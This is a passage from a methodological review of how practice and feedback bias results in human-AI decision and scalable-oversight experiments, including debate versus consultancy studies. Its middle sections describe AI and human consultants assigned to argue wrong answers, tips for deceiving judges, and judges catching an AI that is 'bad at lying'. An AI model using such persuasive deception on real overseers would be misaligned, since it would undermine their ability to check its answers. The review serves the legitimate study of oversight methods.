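The broadest evidence on feedback comes from the August 2026 version of the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which covers 370 effect sizes from 74 studies. The typical study offered no practice, but participants had practice trials in 155 of the effect sizes. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback during the main task, nearly always after every item. Berger and colleagues also cite a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision making, only six of which offered outcome feedback.

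The table gives their estimates of synergy in standard deviations. A positive number means that people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. An explanation is information about how the AI reached its answer.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
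| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The lower two rows cover only the comparisons in which the AI gave explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn whether the AI is reliable. Without such feedback, a persuasive explanation might encourage people to accept wrong answers, which would raise b.

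The evidence for this is limited. Only the negative estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The 24 effect sizes for explanations with feedback come from at most four studies. With explanations, the interval for the difference feedback makes runs from 0 to 0.94, so the difference could be negligible or very large.

Berger and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had higher synergy for another reason, such as easier tasks. They repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes a few alternative explanations less likely, but it cannot replace an experiment.

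Most of the studies report only average performance over the whole session, which mixes answers from before and after people had learned anything. Of the ten studies with feedback, three report how people's use of the AI changed over time. Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that recorded individual trials. People learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when they had informative signals to learn from.

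Synergy can also rise while the oversight gain stays the same. Suppose an AI scores 80% alone, people score 70% alone, and people with the AI score 76%. The gain is six points and the synergy is −4. If feedback teaches people the task and adds four points to their scores both with and without the AI, synergy rises to zero, but the gain is still six points because the assistant is no more useful to them than before.

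How much people can learn from feedback depends on the task. Berger and colleagues note that learning is easier when feedback is accurate and prompt, and people can see features that predict the right answer. This may be why De Boo's readers gained no more from their software after a researcher discussed every case with them, since a correct mark on a faint nodule can look much like a false one.

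### Explaining the assistant in advance

Researchers can also describe an assistant's strengths and weaknesses instead of leaving people to discover them. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, 2024) compared two tutorials for an AI that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. The participants were 20 radiologists and residents from seven Dutch hospitals. Both tutorials used three scans to illustrate an obvious cancer, false alarms and nodules that the AI had missed. The informative tutorial explained these examples. The reflective one added four questions about what the AI could do, with feedback on the answers.

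The radiologists understood the AI better after the tutorials, correctly answering an average of 8.6 out of 11 questions about its abilities, up from 5.7 beforehand. The reflective tutorial had no detectable advantage. Answering the same questions beforehand may have helped both groups by showing them what to look for. Their scores did not improve further after they used the AI on seven scans.

Trust did not change significantly in the group as a whole, but it fell during the seven scans among those who could see each nodule's features, such as its size and margins, next to the AI's prediction. Some of them noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules that looked alike. Ewals suggests that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the AI may really have been inconsistent.

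The choice of tutorial had no detectable effect on how the radiologists used the AI's advice either. Over 140 readings, they changed their nodule count 27 times and their advice about follow-up scans 12 times. Their follow-up advice was correct in 94 readings before they saw the AI's output and in 100 afterwards. No group skipped the tutorials, so the experiment doesn't show whether either one contributed to this improvement. A better understanding of the AI might have led to better use of it, but with only ten people per tutorial, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two.

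*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) included a group with almost no introduction to the AI. Sixty people played a surveillance game in which they and an AI each flew an aircraft to identify targets and any weapons they carried. Twenty people read a six-page document about the AI's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, another 20 played a training round with it, and the remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

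| Introduction | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz about the AI (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Training round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

Average scores were almost the same, and the differences in the quiz were not statistically significant. But people who had read the document or played the training round were quicker to give the dangerous job of identifying weapons to the AI, whose aircraft could withstand more damage. The others increasingly did the same in later rounds, so finding a sensible strategy sooner may have been much of the benefit of an introduction.

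The document also seems to have made people cautious. Many of its readers left all the dangerous work to the AI, which reliably earned them about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. People who had practiced with the AI were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, having had a chance to try this when nothing was at stake. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice.

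Eight of the people who read the document said they needed one or two rounds before they could use its information. As a group, they had the highest average score in the final round. An evaluation that stopped after the first round could therefore have made the document look less useful than it was. The task was a game, though, and nobody had to judge whether the AI's answers were correct.

### When trained users follow wrong advice

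Longer training doesn't necessarily protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

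Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the errors had no effect on the other cases, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 28 points.

The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after the training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped, if at all. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference measures the harm from the inserted errors, not the effect of working with AI rather than without it.

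A larger experiment did compare people with and without training in how to use the AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. After a first task without AI, they randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

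About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. The other half had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers hid important details of this second problem in interview notes so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
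| Brand task: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence rating | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The overview slightly but significantly improved the quality of work on the shoe task. On the brand task, consultants who had received it were the least likely to be right. They also finished fastest, and their answers were rated the most coherent, so a manager who judged answers by their coherence might have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

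GPT-4 clearly made consultants worse at the brand task, but it is less clear that the overview added to the harm. The two groups with GPT-4 differed by 11 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −1 to 23 points. The result is still a reason not to assume that training people to use an AI will also make them better at catching its mistakes.

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview may have encouraged this by making GPT-4 easier to use and its answers more polished. Training that included examples of convincing but wrong answers might have had a different effect. Researchers who used only the shoe task would have found that the overview improved the quality of people's work. If they had measured only correct answers on the brand task, they would have found no sign of a benefit.

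## How did experiments on AI oversight handle practice, and could it have moved their results?

The best-known experiments on AI oversight gave overseers practice ranging from an 18-minute tutorial to several months of judging. Most of the experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Their designs still help show how practice can affect a result.

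### A hundred questions with help, then a hundred without

Bowman and colleagues analyzed results from eight people. Four answered exam questions from the MMLU dataset, and four answered questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone, and saw the correct answer after every question.

| Questions | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Gain |
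|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams (MMLU) | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% | 18.2 points |
| Stories (QuALITY) | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 28.2 points |

More elaborate prompting raised the model's own accuracy to about 66% on the exams and 67% on the stories, which was about ten points below the accuracy of the people using it.

Before they began, participants received instructions that suggested asking the model for quotations, for the best arguments for and against each answer, and for criticism of its own replies. The instructions also recommended resetting the conversation often, because the model tended not to contradict itself, and warned that people who simply asked it for the answer would be right less than three quarters of the time.

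Accuracy with the model barely changed over the 100 questions. Five of the eight people did better in the second half, and the average improvement was 0.7%. They may have already learned most of what they needed from the advice, or there may have been little to learn.

But this is a weak test of learning. With 400 answers in each half, a 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points, even if the answers are independent. On the hypothetical learning curve used earlier, aided accuracy would have risen by 6.5 points between the halves, which is just inside that range.

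Comparing halves also hides fast learning. Suppose participants start ten points below their eventual level and catch up steadily over the first ten questions. Their average for the first 50 questions would be only one point lower than for the second 50. Learning this fast would hardly affect the results of a study with 100 questions per person, but it would matter a lot in a study with four.

### When learning makes the gain look too large

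Bowman and colleagues argue that any learning would have made the measured gain too small, because everyone used the model first. They call this a bias toward a null result.

This argument works for skills that people can use without the model, such as skimming a story in five minutes, but it fails if people got tired. On the exam questions, participants held 100 conversations with the model, averaging 10.9 turns each, before they began the unaided half. If fatigue or boredom lowered their unaided accuracy by five points, the true gain was 13.2 points rather than 18.2. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, although Bowman and colleagues believe they all made a serious effort.

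The argument also fails for skill at using the model, which raises aided accuracy without helping people afterwards. Participants could develop this skill partly because they saw the correct answers and so learned which strategies worked. People overseeing a system that knows more than they do would not have this advantage, so the measured gain could overstate how much they would benefit. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the answers removes a major difficulty of oversight, which is recognizing when a method has become reliable enough to use. They planned to have people practice on a different task in later work.

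These biases are unlikely to account for most of the benefit. Fatigue alone could explain the gains only if it had made people 18 points worse on the exam questions and 28 points worse on the story questions. The two sets of 100 questions may have differed somewhat in difficulty, but Bowman and colleagues chose them at random, so a difference that large would also be surprising.

### Did people need practice to benefit?

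Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed these data and suggested a simpler explanation for the gain on the exam questions: people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, without needing much skill at cross-examining it. In both the original data and a replication, participants were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn.

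Long conversations did not necessarily make people less accurate. People probably talked to the model for longer when a question was hard, and they would have done worse on those questions anyway. But a rough calculation shows that the proposed strategy could produce a gain of about the right size. Let k be the share of questions to which a person knows the answer, and suppose the person guesses among four options on the others. Unaided accuracy is then

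k + (1 − k)/4.

This equals 57.2% if k is about 43%. If the person accepts the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, aided accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%.

The participants actually scored 75.4%, but this close match does not prove that they used this strategy. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can. That probably overestimates its accuracy on the questions people can't answer, since some questions are hard for everyone. If so, participants must have done more than defer to score that high.

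The same calculation predicts 72% for the story questions, nearly five points below the actual 76.8%. On those questions, people could also improve on the model's answers by searching the text to check its quotations.

Someone new to the assistant could answer the questions they know and defer to it on the rest. If most of the gain on the exam questions came from this strategy, the study's result should depend little on practice. The strategy would become less useful as models improved, though, because people would know fewer answers that the model did not.

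### Judges who learned debate first

Unequal practice is a more serious concern in Michael and colleagues' study, which compared debate with consultancy. The 19 participants, who both judged and argued, were 12 members of New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student. At least 15 had debated competitively for a year or more before the experiment, but few people have comparable experience of questioning a consultant who might be lying.

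The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June. It added AI experts in July and stopped collecting data in August.

| Method | Sessions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between AIs | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with an AI | 76 | 80% |

Debate did better than consultancy by ten points with human experts (p = 0.04), but there was no significant difference with AI experts. If judges had reached one more correct verdict in the 96 consultancies, the p-value for human experts would have been about 0.07, above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

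Michael and colleagues deliberately showed judges the correct answer after every session. They wanted to learn how well each method works when everyone involved is skilled at it, and they used feedback to get closer to that in a limited number of sessions. For that purpose, the source of bias is the early sessions with inexperienced judges.

The timing could have biased the comparison in either direction. By June, many judges had spent months weighing quotations, reading arguments and deciding how confident to be. This general experience would have helped them in consultancies but not in the earliest debates, making debate's lead look too small. However, they had also had much longer to learn what is specific to debate than what is specific to consultancy, which would make the lead look too large.

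For example, suppose general practice had added two points to accuracy by the time of a typical debate and four by the time of a typical consultancy, and practice with the specific method had added five points in debates and two in consultancies. Debate's measured lead would then be one point too large. If method-specific practice had added only three points in debates, the lead would be one point too small. Nothing published about the study shows which case is closer to the truth.

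The team also held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong. Participants were already experienced at judging human debates when these began, so the discussions focused mostly on consultancy and AI experts. Judges learned to demand longer quotations from specific parts of the story, and to argue for the opposite answer and see how the consultant responded. This would have reduced the advantage debate had from judges' earlier practice.

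But the same discussions also taught people how to deceive judges better. One tip for a dishonest consultant was to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The consultants' practice may therefore have lowered judges' accuracy in consultancies even while the judges themselves were improving.

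Judges found that an AI expert arguing for a wrong answer would sometimes reveal this when asked to summarize the whole story or asked about the other answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it was arguing for the right one. Michael and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the model being bad at lying. The judges' questions may have contributed too, in which case new judges would probably have done worse than the 80% average. The judges also differed from one another more in AI consultancy than with any other method, perhaps because only some had learned to ask these questions.

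### What the robustness check leaves out

People joined and left the experiment over the spring and summer, so the mix of judges differed between methods. Michael and colleagues checked whether this explained debate's lead by fitting a statistical model that gave each judge their own level of skill. Debate still did better (p = 0.0487). A typical judge's estimated accuracy was about 86% in debates and 75% in consultancies.

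This check adjusts for who the judges were, but not for how experienced they were at the time. The model gives each judge a single overall skill level, whether they were judging their first debate in February or their fiftieth session in August. If a judge did all their debates before their consultancies, the model cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the date.

A reanalysis could add the number of sessions each judge had completed:

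log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's skill + method + b × (earlier sessions of any kind) + c × (earlier sessions with the same method).

Here b measures general learning and c measures learning specific to the method. The method term would then compare debate and consultancy for judges with equal experience of each. Unequal practice would be a plausible explanation for part of the ten-point gap if accuracy in consultancies climbed steadily from a judge's first session to their last, and a less convincing one if accuracy stayed flat.

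People who joined in June or later, if there were any, would be the most useful for this purpose because they would have started both methods at about the same time. Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their debates, so others could attempt the analysis if the dataset records the order of the sessions.

The answer would probably be imprecise, however, because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts in the human consultancies and about as many in the human debates. Participants averaged roughly eight human debates and five human consultancies each, which is little data for estimating how anyone's performance changed.

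### Equal practice with both methods

Khan and colleagues avoided most of this problem. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and had them judge 24 training questions in a week, six with each of four methods. The methods were interactive and static versions of debate and consultancy. Judges could ask the AI experts questions in the interactive versions but only read a finished transcript in the static ones.

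The recruits saw the correct answers during training, but the training questions were easier than those in the main test and covered news articles rather than science fiction. This is close to what Bowman and colleagues had proposed, since it lets people learn the methods without getting feedback on the kind of question the researchers care about. The recruits then judged 24 harder questions without seeing the answers, and the team kept 21 of the 30 recruits. Those who stayed spent another hour or two on a game that teaches players to state their confidence accurately.

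The judges got more practice over the next five weeks, when Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments to refine their prompts, their AI experts and the format of the arguments. The researchers assigned every experiment to all the judges and collected 2,362 verdicts, an average of about 112 per judge. Including training and screening, the typical judge had answered around 160 questions before the main test, which had 47.

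| Stage | Questions or verdicts per judge | Correct answers shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 | Yes |
| Screening | 24 | No |
| Seven smaller experiments | About 112 | No |
| Main test | About 45 | No |

In the main test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Each judge did about the same number of sessions with each method, in random order, so general improvement or fatigue during the test should have affected debate and consultancy about equally.

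Practice before the test was less balanced because one of the seven smaller experiments, with 336 verdicts, used only debates. If the other six divided their verdicts evenly, each judge had done about 64 debates and 48 consultancies before the test. That imbalance is modest, and 48 consultancies is far more than most judges in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues could have done.

The static sessions are further evidence that practice was not the main reason for debate's lead. In static consultancy, a language model questioned the consultant, so the human judge's skill at cross-examination could not affect the conversation. Debate still did better in these sessions (p = 0.001), as it did in the interactive ones (p = 0.048).

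Debate also did better than consultancy in every smaller experiment that included both, beginning with the first. By then, judges had done 24 sessions of each kind in training and screening. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% from the first experiment to the main test. This suggests that judges did not improve dramatically, but it doesn't rule out learning. The team changed the questions and the AI experts each time, and harder questions or more persuasive wrong answers could have hidden an improvement.

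Consultancy remained difficult even for experienced judges. Sixteen judges answered a survey after about 100 questions each, and three quarters of them said debates were easier to judge. In the main test, 74% of the mistakes in consultancies involved failing to extract important evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Judges got no feedback after training, so they may have had little chance to learn that the questions they asked consultants weren't working.

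Debate led consultancy by ten points both in the study by Michael and colleagues and in the one by Khan and colleagues, even though Khan and colleagues gave their judges plenty of practice with consultancy. This makes it less likely that unequal practice explains most of debate's lead in the study by Michael and colleagues. But the experts in the study by Khan and colleagues were AIs, and Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when they used AI experts, so the two results confirm each other less directly than they appear to.

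### The baseline without help

Khan and colleagues also found that judges with no transcript were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Subtracting the 60% from the accuracy in debates gives an oversight gain of 28 points.

They collected this baseline about three weeks after the main test began, using a different set of 24 questions. By then the judges had more experience than at any earlier point, which might make the gain look too small. The effect is probably slight, because judges can't learn from practice what happened in a story they haven't read. At most, they might have learned what wrong answers to these questions tend to look like. A chance difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions may be a larger source of error.

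The judges in this study were experienced and screened, and they worked without feedback. The results are therefore more relevant to organizations that employ trained raters to check AI output than to members of the public judging their first debate.

### Borrowed strategies and four questions each

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues was at the opposite extreme. They recruited 192 people online, who spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial and then answered just four questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. For each one, they gave an initial answer, chatted with a language model, and then gave a final answer.

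The tutorial included strategies that Bowman's participants had discovered, such as requesting specific facts before asking for help with the whole question. Participants also knew that the model was usually right, which is a form of familiarization. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still significantly below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. In the earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, people had beaten the model by about ten points.

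Lack of practice is one possible reason for the difference. With only four questions, someone who is still learning the interface during the first has used up a quarter of the test. Reading about a strategy is also different from trying it and seeing it work. By contrast, Bowman's participants answered 100 questions with the model and saw the answer to each.

But Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people would know little that the model did not. There were only two options per question, so an initial accuracy of 55% is what we would expect from people who knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had kept those answers and deferred to the model on everything else, they would have scored

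0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 77.5%.

This strategy is only 2.5 points better than always accepting the model's answer. On the earlier study's exam questions, it would have beaten the model's direct answers by about 18 points. So even well-practiced people would have found it hard to do much better than the model here, unless they had also learned to detect its mistakes.

Bowman's participants were as new to the task on their first four questions as Recchia's participants were, so their scores on those questions would be useful to know. But eight people answering four questions each gives only 32 answers, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. Giving new participants Recchia's questions after different amounts of practice would be a fairer test.

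Before chatting, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% for participants who read them and 69% for those who did not. In an exploratory analysis, however, the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues included the arguments because considering both sides can reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. The arguments may also have served as practice. On every question, people saw the model argue for something false, so they could quickly learn that it can sound convincing when it is wrong. People with more experience of the model might already know this and benefit less from the arguments.

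### Sixteen hours of research

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They recruited 106 freelancers who had already completed a miniature version of the task and whom a researcher or project manager had judged to be prompt, committed and cooperative. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online, or about 16 hours per person in total.

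A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These research guidelines did not improve accuracy, as people who had them were right on 73% of questions, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). Ten people who researched without AI scored 73%.

The comparison with these ten people is too imprecise to show that GPT-4's answers were useless. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With so much variation, the measured gain of about one point is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction. The researchers also did not assign people to this group at random.

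The 106 people took part in two waves. In the first, those with guidelines scored 72%, significantly worse than the 74% scored by those without them. In the second, those with guidelines scored 75% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. These results might seem to show that better preparation made the guidelines more useful.

Between the waves, Recchia and colleagues rewrote the instructions, paid people an extra $20 for reading them, and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They also told people more clearly that they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question. The two waves also had different participants, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

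The effect of the guidelines may not have really changed between the waves. It differed by about three points, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives this difference a standard error of about two points, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

This experiment is better suited than the others to measuring learning. Each person answered the 48 questions in a random order, so early questions should be no harder on average than late ones. Researchers could compare the effect of the guidelines on each person's first 12 questions with the effect on their last 12. If the guidelines were distracting at first but became useful with practice, the effect would be negative early on and then improve. With about 53 people in each group, the estimated change would have a margin of error of around seven points, so researchers could detect only a substantial improvement.

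The same comparison could show whether long practice makes people too trusting. Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this rise in confidence as confirmation bias, and it persisted in the second wave despite the bonus for correct answers. If people came to trust GPT-4 more with each question they researched, an evaluation with experienced overseers would find more over-reliance than one with beginners.

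### A change between two waves of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind have the most direct evidence that a measured gain can change over time. Their six-point gain from assistance disappeared in the later wave as unaided accuracy rose. If practice caused the change, the first wave's result overstated how much the assistance would help experienced workers.

This is consistent with the small improvement that Bowman and colleagues found. Their comparison of halves covers only questions that people answered with the model, whereas the increase at DeepMind was in how well people worked alone. A team that monitors only aided performance could see no sign of learning and miss why its measured gain is shrinking.

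The DeepMind workers also judged many similar items, whereas the exam questions were varied. Practice at the task may therefore be a bigger problem in evaluations where overseers repeat the same kind of check, as professional raters usually do.

A different mix of people could also explain the change, because Jain and colleagues did not randomize how much experience participants had before the test. None of the other teams did either, and no published oversight experiment appears to have randomized the amount of practice.

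The table compares the experiments. The last column gives the likely bias if their results are used to predict those of experienced overseers who never learn whether they were right.

| Experiment | Overseers | Practice and feedback | Main result | Likely bias from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 analyzed, 4 per task | Written tips; 100 aided questions, then 100 unaided; answers shown throughout | Gains of 18.2 and 28.2 points | Either direction: feedback and fatigue inflate the gain, while learning the task reduces it |
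| Michael and colleagues | 19, mostly competitive debaters | Debates from February, consultancies from June; answers shown after each session | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% | Either direction for debate's lead |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 chosen from 30 | About 160 questions before the main test; answers shown only in training | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% | Probably small |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 online participants | Median 18-minute tutorial; 4 questions each | 71% with the model, 75% for the model alone | Gain too small if people improve with practice |
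| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 selected freelancers | Miniature version of the task; 48 questions over several weeks | 73% with guidelines, 74% without | Unclear; early questions may understate the value of guidelines |
| Jain and colleagues, first wave | Online fact-checkers | Short tutorial and quiz | Gain of 6 points on difficult sentences | Gain too large if practice explains the later change |

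## Which level of familiarity should a study measure, and what design isolates its effect?

Researchers can test newcomers, test people who already know the assistant, or measure how the gain from using it changes with experience. Testing newcomers makes sense if many of the eventual overseers will be new to the tool, as when an organization hires raters for a few days at a time. But a short test of newcomers may mostly record early mistakes that would fade with practice. For this reason, Berger and colleagues suggest that pooling results from the later part of each study would better reflect what people can achieve with AI.

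Testing only trained users has drawbacks too. Researchers may train people more thoroughly than any employer will. Long use can also make people less careful, so training doesn't always favor the assistant.

Researchers don't have to choose one level of experience if they report the gain at several. On the invented learning curve used earlier, the gain is −2 points for a newcomer and 12.7 points for someone who has done 100 items. If 80% of an organization's overseers are newcomers and the rest have done 100 items, the average gain is 0.9 points. If only 20% are newcomers, it is 9.7 points. An organization that knows the gain at both levels can calculate the average for its own staff and update it as people join or gain experience. A team that can measure only one level should choose the one closest to the intended use.

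### Is learning part of the assistant's effect?

One objection is that learning is part of what an assistant does to people, so researchers should not try to remove it. An assistant that people master in ten minutes is more useful than an equally accurate one that takes a month to learn. Teaching people the task is also a real benefit.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a global effect that includes all of this learning. It compares people who have had assistance on every decision so far with people who have never had it. This is a sensible comparison for an organization deciding whether to introduce an assistant.

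However, the global effect can be different after 10 decisions than after 1,000, so researchers who include learning in the effect still have to say how much learning they mean. For example, they could define the effect as "the gain after 100 items, including whatever people learned from them."

### New operations and inexperienced surgeons

Surgical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because surgeons usually know the standard operation well when a trial of a new one begins. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009) describes a randomized trial of a newer stomach cancer operation called D2. Unlike previous studies, the trial found more complications with D2 than with the alternative. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning D2 during the trial.

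Waiting until surgeons have mastered an operation creates a different problem, because by then many may be convinced that it works and unwilling to randomize patients. Cook quotes "Buxton's law" that it is always too early for a rigorous evaluation until suddenly it is too late. METR had similar trouble when developers who were used to AI declined to work without it.

The ROLARR trial shows how much experience can matter. It randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robotic surgery or standard keyhole surgery, and counted how often surgeons had to switch to open surgery. Every surgeon had already done at least ten operations of each kind. The organizers hoped this much experience would keep surgeons' learning from affecting the results.

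Surgeons switched in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of standard ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61 (below 1 favors the robot), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) then estimated the odds ratio at different levels of experience. The figures below are for surgeons with 91 previous standard keyhole operations, the median in the trial.

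| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

Using the robot made almost no difference to how often surgeons with 30 previous robotic operations switched to open surgery, but it made a large difference for surgeons with 100. The trial's minimum of ten previous operations therefore did not eliminate the effects of learning. These estimates are uncertain because surgeons switched only 47 times in total. The trial also did not randomize experience, so the most experienced robotic surgeons may have differed in other ways.

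### Experts, ordinary surgeons or a curve

*Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes two approaches. Some researchers admit only surgeons who have finished learning, which shows what an operation can achieve when experts perform it but not what most patients will get. Others recruit a representative mix of surgeons. The result applies to ordinary practice at the time of the trial, but surgeons keep gaining experience, so the mix may have changed by the time anyone acts on the result. Corrigan and colleagues prefer to design trials that estimate the effect at each level of experience.

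Such estimates need better methods than surgical researchers have traditionally used. Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies*, reviewed 272 studies of learning. Sixty percent divided the data into consecutive parts, such as halves or thirds, and only 14% attempted a more formal statistical analysis. Ramsay and colleagues recommend recording the operator's experience at every procedure and describing a learning curve by how fast people learn, how long they go on learning and how skilled they end up.

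In an expertise-based trial, each surgeon performs only the operation they know well, and researchers randomly assign patients to one group of surgeons or the other. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues argued for this design in 2005, though the protocol for a shoulder surgery trial, *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, traces the idea to Van der Linden in 1980. The design avoids comparing an operation that surgeons know well with one they are still learning, but any other difference between the two groups of surgeons can affect the result.

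*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 such trials in surgery, psychotherapy and other fields. Only 12 reported what qualified someone to deliver each of the two treatments. Eight randomly assigned the practitioners themselves to a treatment, which makes the two groups of practitioners more comparable.

### What carries over to oversight

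Like the ROLARR surgeons, overseers may be experts at working without the tool being tested but beginners at using it. ROLARR also suggests that a few practice cases chosen by guesswork may not be enough.

An expertise-based design could suit a comparison of debate and consultancy. Researchers could train some judges only in debate and others only in consultancy, then give both groups the same questions. They should assign judges randomly, because experienced debaters who choose debate may differ from people who choose consultancy. The design is less suitable for comparing regular users of an assistant with people who have always worked alone, since the two groups may already differ in ability.

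The biggest difference from surgical trials is that oversight researchers can often control experience. Corrigan and colleagues consider it ideal to randomize both the operation and the surgeon's experience, but doubt this is feasible in most surgical trials. An oversight team can randomly assign recruits to ten minutes or ten hours of practice, and nobody gets hurt if beginners make mistakes on test items.

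The surgical advice to wait until a technique has stabilized is harder to follow with AI assistants, because developers may update them every few months. Researchers can at least use the same version throughout a study.

### A four-group experiment

The most direct way to find out how practice affects the gain is to randomize both practice and assistance:

1. Choose two levels of practice that matter for the intended use, such as a short tutorial and the same tutorial followed by 100 practice items.
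2. Randomly assign each overseer to low or high practice, and to aided or unaided testing. This makes four groups.
3. Give both high-practice groups the same practice items and the same feedback. The group that will have the assistant in the test practices with it, and the other group practices without it.
4. Test everyone on the same new items, in random order and without feedback. If the practice is long, hold the test on another day so that the high-practice groups aren't tired.
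5. Calculate the gain at each level of practice, then subtract the low-practice gain from the high-practice gain. This difference is the interaction between practice and assistance:

interaction = (A_high − U_high) − (A_low − U_low),

where A and U are again aided and unaided accuracy.

Researchers should analyze everyone they randomized, including people who did badly on the 100 practice items. Some people will drop out during practice, and researchers should try to test them anyway.

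The test should be short, because the low-practice groups learn while they take it. On the invented learning curve, the interaction between 0 and 100 practice items falls from 13.0 points with a 10-item test to 10.3 with a 30-item test and 5.4 with a 100-item test.

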